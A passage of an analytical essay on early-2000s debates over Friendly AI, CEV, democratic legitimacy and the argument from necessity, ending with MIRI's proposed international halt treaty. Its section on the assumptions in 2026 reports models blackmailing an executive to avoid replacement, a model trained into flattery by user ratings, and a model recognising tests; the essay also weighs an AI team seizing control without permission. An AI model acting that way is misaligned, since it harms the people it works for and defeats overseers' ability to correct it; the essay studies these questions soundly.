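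Still, Yudkowsky gave present-day voters very little to do. In January 2002 he had told the sociologist James Hughes that the institute recommended no form of government, because "human politics are a temporary means to a transhuman end". He called this apolitical. A critic could fairly answer that a group takes a very strong political position when it plans to transform the world and expects the world to soon outgrow politics. Hibbard exaggerated when he spoke of contempt for the public, but he was right that the institute did not intend to consult the public.

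### Good decisions and the right to decide

People value democracy for two reasons, which led to different conclusions in this debate. It may produce better decisions than the alternatives, by pooling what people know and stopping the powerful from ruling for their own benefit. It may also give a government its right to decide, so that a law binds the people who voted against it even if an expert would have written a slightly better one.

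Hibbard argued from both results and authority. His critique is mostly about results, since it presents regulation as the way to get safe AI. He ended his message of 29 May with a section called "The consent of the governed", where he first made another point about results, that people resist changes others force on them. He then added that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe Singularity should "respect them enough to get the public involved and consenting". This is a claim about authority, and it would hold even if the public's involvement made no difference to safety.

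Yudkowsky's remark about infallibility addresses only the claim about results. A jury's verdict can bind a jailer even though juries make mistakes. Hibbard had never said that voters were infallible. Even Samantha Atkins, who did mention "the real authority", opposed giving it to the public, but her only argument was that the public is ignorant.

Yudkowsky had come closer to the question of authority in June 2002, when he told Leitl that even a two-thirds majority of all sentient beings could be mistaken or "lack the entitlement to enforce its consensus view on others". Lacking the entitlement is a separate problem from being mistaken, and he was right about it, since no majority is entitled to vote a minority into slavery. *Reason*'s *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy* later criticised Hughes on similar grounds, accusing him of "fetishizing democratic decision-making over the protection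 of minority rights".

But limiting what majorities may do doesn't give the power they are denied to anyone else. If two thirds of all sentient beings can lack the entitlement to enforce something, two programmers need a very good justification for claiming it themselves. In the same message, Yudkowsky said that a Friendly AI must contain the principles governing what kind of morality "it is legitimate to pass on to an AI". Those principles cover what the programmers may pass on, but not who may authorise them to do it.

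His remark that there would be "nothing worth voting on" has the same gap, because it assumes that votes exist only to settle conflicts of interest. Suppose a decorator repaints every house in a street overnight, each in the colour its owner would have chosen. He gains nothing, and nobody's interests conflict with his, but the owners can still object that he didn't ask their permission.

In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react" and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through government. A third option is to persuade other builders. In 2003 Yudkowsky had said that he saw no hope of making a Friendly AI without a builder's wholehearted cooperation. Persuasion respects the builders' freedom, but it gives everyone else no say and does nothing about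 a builder who refuses.

Hibbard's own plan also faces a legitimacy objection. He imagined an American law and perhaps an American project, supplemented by treaties and international inspections. In 2003 Americans were less than 5% of the world's population. Their votes could authorise Congress to regulate American laboratories, but not to build an AI that would govern people in other countries. If the institute lacked the world's permission, so did the United States, although American voters could at least vote their government out.

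In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) objected to CEV on democratic grounds. He placed CEV in the tradition of enlightened despotism, whose defenders thought a monarch could be legitimate because he pursued the people's interests, which the people themselves often misunderstood. He also saw in it an unconscious echo of Marxism-Leninism, in which the masses suffer from false consciousness and the Party knows what they really want. The parallel is fair where an AI acts on people's predicted wishes against their stated ones. It is less fair in that Yudkowsky said CEV "has no moral authority", whereas Leninists claimed such authority for the Party. Hughes leaves this statement out, though he quotes Yudkowsky's remark, in answer to the same question, on the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition. Hughes argued instead that cognitive enhancement, assistive AI and better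 communication would strengthen democracy by helping ordinary citizens know and pursue their own interests. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the public too ignorant to decide, if there is time for it to work. He admitted that he too would be tempted by an enlightened machine despot if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward.

### The six assumptions in 2026

Hibbard disowned several of the assumptions that Yudkowsky attributed to him, so their exchange can't be read simply as a win for one of them.

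Most people use AI as a tool, but experiments, at least, contradict the idea that AIs are just tools for their users' short-term goals. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies handled email for an invented firm, and many of them blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them, although no user had asked them to.

The claim that power follows computing resources and everyone has much the same theory has largely proved true, though "proportional" is too strong. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released a model that roughly matched one OpenAI had released only months earlier. That same month, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, enough for a hundred of Hibbard's $5 billion computers. By October OpenAI counted 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, some of whom certainly have the close personal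 relationship with it that he predicted.

OpenAI is also the best evidence for Hibbard's claim that wealthy organisations would end up with the researchers' ideas. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity. After a reorganisation in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%, although the foundation still appoints the board. Yudkowsky, who had told Hibbard "I am not for sale at any price", kept his word, but his institute never built an AI.

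It is still an open question whether there will be a seed AI or a hard takeoff. Several companies have advanced within months of one another, and governments have had years to respond, much as Hibbard expected. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AIs do the work of improving AI, and METR has already studied how much AIs are speeding up research at Anthropic. Progress that began gradually could still end suddenly, which Hibbard also expected.

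An incident in April 2025 contradicts the assumption that *AI morality is easy to specify*, as both men would have predicted. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had learned to please people as measured by their own reports, a very mild version of the problem illustrated by the smiling mannequins.

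The claim that *the design contains choices worth a political fight* holds for present AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", so at least one government thought it knew which settings it cared about. Yudkowsky could call this ordinary politics, as he had said he might. Whether the claim holds for an AI capable of a hard takeoff is an open question. Yudkowsky also compared the value of settling such fights with the value of leaving the work to the most competent builders, and that comparison remains unresolved too.

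Modern AI models contradict the assumption, as worded, that *officials can read an AI's morality from its design*. A model consists of billions of numbers adjusted in training, and its makers cannot read its values off them. They test its behaviour instead, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Hibbard's more modest hope, that the law would make designers account for the safety of their work, has partly come true.

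The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The maker must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, order the maker to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let officials block a launch. Neither law requires the licences or resident inspectors that Hibbard wanted.

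Both laws count total operations, whereas Hibbard's draft limited speed. A machine running at his limit of 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach the European threshold. AI companies now buy chips by the hundred thousand that each run at roughly that speed, so his draft would have covered each chip individually.

The thresholds are useful only if he was right that powerful AI needs enormous computers. If, as Yudkowsky claimed in 2000, a small team with better theory could manage with far less computing power, that team could stay under both thresholds. The European duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market, so the Commission might never notice a team that planned to launch its AI without selling it.

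## Hubris and the argument from necessity

A small team that launched an AI before any government noticed would have to be very sure of its own judgment. Eugen Leitl thought nobody should be that sure. On 8 June 2002 he told Yudkowsky on the Extropians list that "as a human you're too limited to allow decisions on this scale", and that he trusted nobody's judgment on such decisions. He said he liked AI "just fine" but disliked the idea of a superhuman AI improving itself in a runaway loop while people could only watch.

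This is the most general form of the hubris complaint. Leitl did not claim that Yudkowsky was less wise than other people, so the institute could not have satisfied him by hiring wiser staff.

### Handing the decision to a better mind

Yudkowsky replied within the hour that he did not trust anybody's judgment either, and that this was why a Friendly AI had to be more than a proxy for its programmers. Leitl said this missed his point, which was that he did not trust Yudkowsky, or anyone else "who goes on two legs", to build a runaway seed AI at all, Friendly or not. Yudkowsky answered, "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI."

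That answer is circular, because humans have to build the Friendly AI first. The idea behind it is more reasonable. A mediocre chess player can write a program that plays much better than she does, and she can confirm this by losing to it. Likewise, the five members of the charitable society might know that they are unfit to govern the province and still recognise a good governor. If the AI would judge better than its makers, their moral blind spots would matter much less.

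Programmers can tell that a chess program plays better than they do because it beats them, but moral judgment has no comparable test. In the 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky gave a general safety rule of trusting nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". Under that rule, the programmers should verify before launch that the AI is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. But they would have to make that judgment themselves, and if they are bad at checking AIs, they may also be bad at judging how well the AI checks.

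He also told programmers never to act "without giving some humane higher intelligence a veto", because "Thou art not that smart." This warning is very close to Leitl's charge. An unfinished AI that was already wiser than its makers could perhaps veto its own launch, but no such AI existed to veto the decision to start building.

Yudkowsky's answer therefore leaves much of the presumption in place. The programmers no longer decide how everyone should live, but they still decide that a superintelligence should exist, that their design works and that the time has come. These questions are narrower, and some are factual, but a mistake about any of them could still kill everyone.

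The risk also grows with the number of teams. Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe. The chance that at least one launches a dangerous AI is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas later called this the unilateralist's curse. It gives even a confident team a reason to wait for others to agree.

Yudkowsky could have replied that if no human is fit to make decisions on this scale, then no human is fit to forbid superintelligence, since a ban would also shape everyone's future. Leitl thought that refraining was different, and told Yudkowsky that building such an AI or not building it was a "purely personal choice". Refraining does not usually require authority. A man who declines to blow up a dam, for example, has not made a decision on behalf of the people in the valley below it. But Yudkowsky expected a catastrophe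 even if he refrained from building the AI.

### From danger to permission

Yudkowsky told Leitl that he expected either a successful Singularity or the extinction of humanity, and that it could go either way. His messages of 2002 and the CEV paper contain most of an argument that this danger entitled the institute to act. Laid out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Unless something prevents it, someone will eventually build a seed AI.

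2. A seed AI built by a careless team will kill everyone.

3. Bans will not prevent this, and they will slow careful researchers before careless ones.

4. A Friendly AI would prevent it, and is the remedy closest to hand.

5. No less drastic remedy would work.

6. If everyone will otherwise die, a team with the only remedy may use it without permission.

Conclusion: a careful team may build and launch a Friendly AI without anyone's permission.

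Yudkowsky never stated the moral premise at step 6 so bluntly, and he was wary of it. He wrote in 2004 that "just because something is necessary doesn't make it less dangerous". He also told Christian Rovner that anyone can refrain from taking over the world when it looks like a bad idea, but that refraining takes courage when it looks like a good one. Without a premise like it, however, the danger is only a reason for someone to act.

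### Whether a careless AI is on its way

Leitl doubted that a sudden Singularity would happen unless someone brought it about, and asked Yudkowsky not to precipitate one "just because we can". Yudkowsky replied that smart minds build smarter minds, which is a positive feedback loop. But positive feedback doesn't always produce runaway growth. If each improvement allows another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement, whereas if each allows another 10% larger, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky's argument depended on AI following something like the second pattern, and in 2002 nobody had evidence about which one it would follow.

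Leitl assumed that any seed AI that took off would by default destroy life on Earth as a side effect. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that at the computing power of the day, someone smart enough to build a seed AI would not by default get it wrong. By 2004, however, he expected careless builders to kill everyone if they succeeded. He thought any one of them would probably fail, but there were plenty of them, and cheaper computing kept making the job easier.

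These statements are compatible if cheap computing lets people succeed without understanding what they are doing. They also suggest that, on Yudkowsky's own account, the danger was still some way off in 2002, which matters to an argument from emergency. Leitl's version of the danger doesn't support the institute's case, because he counted the institute among the teams that would cause it. Step 2 favours a careful team only if the team can tell that it is careful, and careless people seldom realise they are careless.

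Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, still doubted that an AI trained on human happiness would mistake smiley faces for people, and noted that, according to the CEV paper, the AI it proposes would recognise human screams. But like his reply about the mannequins, this point about recognition gives the AI no reason to care about the people it recognises.

### Bans and the vulnerability window

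Leitl wanted governments to regulate seed AI research for as long as people remained vulnerable to such an AI. He called this far from optimal, but knew of nothing better. People were vulnerable because biological minds are slow, and he expected the vulnerability to end when they uploaded to faster hardware. He wanted to block particular routes to a runaway AI "until we feel we're safe".

Yudkowsky asked how long the temporary ban would last and what would end it. He pointed out that uploading millions of people needs enormous computing power, and that somebody with that much in a basement would build an AI first. Leitl had once suggested on a chat channel that a few uploads could hold off enhancing their own intelligence, scan several million people and scatter them across the solar system before anyone lifted that restraint. He now called this idea idiotic and admitted that he had no specific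 scenario. A temporary ban that nobody knows how to end is hard to distinguish from a permanent one, so Yudkowsky's questions were fair.

He also argued that bans slow the wrong people. They hold back nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial before military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a later version of this worry from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones build advanced AI first.

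Appeals to conscience plausibly slow the most conscientious people first. A law enforced by inspectors is less certain to follow that order, since a large commercial laboratory is easier to find than a hobbyist. Yudkowsky also assumed that the people a ban slows first are the safer ones. Yet he expected well-funded university researchers to destroy the world by accident sooner than terrorists would, so a law that slowed the universities first would address the more immediate danger.

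A ban on building a seed AI also would not have to prohibit research on how to make one safe. Leitl himself saw value in research on friendliness, especially if it produced a watertight argument. The institute was mostly doing theoretical work in 2002, and could have continued it under such a ban.

### Whether the institute could win

Yudkowsky would have counted anything that brought in "the transhuman cavalry" as a win. Friendly AI was not the only option, but it seemed "closest at hand". In 2004 he wrote that the institute had to find the money and the people, solve the technical problems and launch its AI before anyone else built a self-improving AI that wasn't Friendly. It would have to do this with a harder task and a smaller budget than its competitors.

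Hibbard thought the institute would lose, since he found it hard to imagine it beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the American Defense Department and the Japanese government. He acknowledged that CEV no longer depended on undefined words, but complained that it still told people to ignore politics.

Hibbard also saw that CEV could work as designed and still rescue nobody. If the AI cannot find a coherent set of wishes, it shuts down, and then nothing stops another team from building a different AI. He considered this the likely result, because any prediction covers many possible futures and humanity might want different things in each. He may have been too pessimistic about that, since the AI could act on whatever wishes those futures share. But he was right that shutting down harmlessly, though a good property, would not resolve the emergency.

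(He raised a mathematical doubt too. The institute hoped to prove that its AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself, and Hibbard cited Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system of this kind leaves some truths unproved. This shows less than he suggested, because the truth the institute needed might be one that the system can prove.)

Robin Hanson objected to treating the matter as a race at all. In a November 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he argued that people can frame any big technology as a total war, and that such a war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". A team that expects its rivals to take everything will hide its work and refuse to cooperate, which gives the rivals a reason to do the same. He also doubted that a small team could get far enough ahead to take over. Douglas Engelbart's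 group set out to build tools for improving its own tools and had demonstrated the computer mouse by 1968, but it lost most of its funding within a few years and displaced nobody. Yudkowsky replied that beliefs create the race only where the leader's advantage is moderate. If the technology has "upward cliffs", somebody will be able to take over regardless of what anyone believes, and he thought AI had them. Hanson said he was still waiting for the argument that it did. If Hanson was right about AI, publicising the argument from necessity helps to create the emergency it describes.

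A successful team might also lose control of its work. Hibbard predicted that the American government would take over the institute's project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He cited the case of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The precedent is weaker than Hibbard suggested, because the government tried to silence Davida rather than take over his project, and it withdrew the secrecy order in 1978. But others found the prediction plausible. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a comparable breakthrough in private hands.

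A government seizure of the AI would affect the plan's legitimacy as well as its chance of success. Officials who seized it would not have promised, as Yudkowsky did, to avoid steering it towards their own values. If a hard takeoff were only days away, a government might not act in time, though it could have learned of the plan much earlier from the institute's website.

### Burden-of-proof tennis

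Yudkowsky repeatedly asked Leitl for an alternative. He said that if Leitl offered none, he could not choose between two plans and would choose the one that somebody had worked out well enough to examine. Sandberg had described a self-organising society that absorbs its disasters, but only in outline. Still, the failure of a few people on an email list to produce a plan is weak evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky's plan was also unfinished, as he admitted to Hibbard the following year. A critic can be right to reject a plan without having a better one, just as someone who cannot perform surgery can know that an untrained man should not operate on a neighbour.

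Leitl said he did not have to prove anything, because Yudkowsky was the one trying to change all the rules, and in an extremely dangerous way. Yudkowsky declined to play "burden-of-proof tennis". He wrote that he could just as easily say Leitl was proposing a regulation where none existed and should have to justify it.

The question matters because neither man had usable numbers. Suppose a team gives its AI a 30% chance of saving everyone and a 70% chance of killing everyone. If humanity has a 10% chance of surviving without the AI, launching triples that chance. If regulation would give humanity a 50% chance, launching cuts that chance by two fifths. The case for launching therefore depends on both estimates, and the team that most wants to launch would be the one making them.

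Ordinary practice favours Leitl. A company has to show that its drug is safe before selling it, and its critics don't have to invent a better one. A superintelligence also can't be recalled the way a legislature can repeal a regulation. Yudkowsky's best reply is that waiting could be irreversible too, if a careless team launches in the meantime. That is a good reason not to wait forever, but a team still has to show that its own AI would work. Emerson's promise of a proof suggests that the institute agreed by 2004.

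### What an emergency permits

Even if all the factual premises are true, the argument from necessity has limits. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a backpacker who gets caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Nearly everyone thinks she may do this without the owner's permission, and that she owes him for the furniture. But nobody thinks she may keep living there after the danger has passed, or change the cabin to suit her taste.

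A woman who shelters in someone else's cabin during a blizzard has a right to be there because of the danger outside. She may use what she needs to survive and stay until she can safely leave, and she remains answerable to the owner. By the same reasoning, a team facing certain extinction might be entitled to launch an AI that only stops other seed AIs. The team would need a further argument to justify founding a new order for the world.

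Yudkowsky twice described CEV as a kind of first aid. He wrote that "Humanity needs emergency first aid" when explaining why the AI should help people without arguing with them. He had also said that forecasts about a whole population might be accurate enough for first aid even if forecasts about individuals were not, and he guessed that people's wishes would agree more reliably the more obvious the need was. The description fits the plan, in which the AI would be readier to prevent things than to bring them about and would aim only to give people a breathing space.

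But in the same answer about forecasts, he said that this accuracy might also be enough for writing the AI's successor and "creating a Nice Place to Live", his name for a world with good background rules that work like laws of nature. His example of a present rule was that people grow old, become sick and die, and he wanted the opposite. Ending old age might be the best thing that ever happened to anyone, but it is not an emergency measure against careless programmers, so the threat they pose does not authorize it. In the same way, an accident that authorizes a medic to stop your bleeding does not authorize him to correct your short sight while you are unconscious.

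The successor could be even more permanent, because the bill of rights that Yudkowsky expected might bind every later system. Hibbard objected to the paper's idea of a "final" state for humanity. He argued that history suggests a process without an end, and he preferred a superintelligence that kept interacting with people. He overstated the objection, because Yudkowsky did not expect people to use CEV forever and wanted the system to leave many choices open. But the objection still applies to any rule that later generations cannot change.

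Defenders of CEV can reply that this emergency, unlike the one in the cabin analogy, has no end. Once people know how to build a seed AI, somebody could build a careless one in any later century, so protection has to last as long as the knowledge does. This is a strong reason for lasting protection, and it shows that the cabin is a poor analogy, but it doesn't justify anything beyond the protection. A guardian could block dangerous AIs indefinitely while living people argued, slowly and in their own words, about old age, bills of rights and whether to replace the guardian. CEV would instead predict how that argument would end and start acting on the prediction.

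### MIRI's turn to an international halt

The institute kept its plan of rescue by AI for a long time. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2014) records Yudkowsky saying in October 2013 that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". By then he did not insist that the work happen "in MIRI's basement". Another project could do it if its members had worried about safety from the start.

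In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it now aimed to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A line of research it began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, and it had spent two years looking for other plans. It chose this one because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than it expected. At a United States Senate forum that year, the majority leader opened by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

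MIRI said it had until recently placed much more hope in AI research because the obstacles to such an agreement were so obvious. It still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan looked worse. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI wrote of braking "for a very long time". By that December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research.

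*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) drafts a treaty for this purpose. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would begin with the United States and China. It would forbid training any AI with more than 10²⁴ operations. About 30 existing models had already used over ten times that many. Governments would move every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored buildings. They would also restrict research that makes AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

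Leitl told Yudkowsky in 2002 that people could influence two things, the number of places where runaway growth might start and the strength of the feedback. Yudkowsky complained that Leitl had not connected these variables to anything in the real world. The draft treaty's limits on clusters and on research correspond to them fairly closely.

MIRI has therefore given up the old argument's premises that bans are hopeless, that a Friendly AI is the nearest remedy, and that nothing less drastic could work. But it holds the premises about danger more firmly than ever. It has not given up on superintelligence, and said in 2024 that never developing it would be an enormous tragedy.

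According to the same announcement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's other leading figure, believe humanity should not attempt to align a superintelligence with its present cognitive ability. They would rather enhance human minds first, for example by uploading, and let the smarter people work out alignment. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought uploading was such an improbable alternative to AI that he would have called it a straw man if Leitl had not been advocating it. He later adopted Leitl's remedy and something close to Leitl's view that humans are too limited for the job.

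The proposed halt fits the limits of an emergency better than CEV did. The halt's stated aim is "breathing room", much like the breathing space of 2004, but states would review the treaty every three years and could leave with twelve months' notice. A state that left would not regain its full freedom, since the other members could use those months to make it unable to pursue superintelligence.

The treaty would also affect people who never agreed to it. The two founding members have about a fifth of the world's population, and China's citizens did not elect their government. If milder measures failed, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence, even in a country that had not signed. They would have to give their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and end the attack once the facility stopped that work, and the council would review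 whether the attack had been necessary. MIRI therefore still accepts that a grave enough danger can justify acting without permission, but it now wants governments to act, in public, where other governments can judge them.
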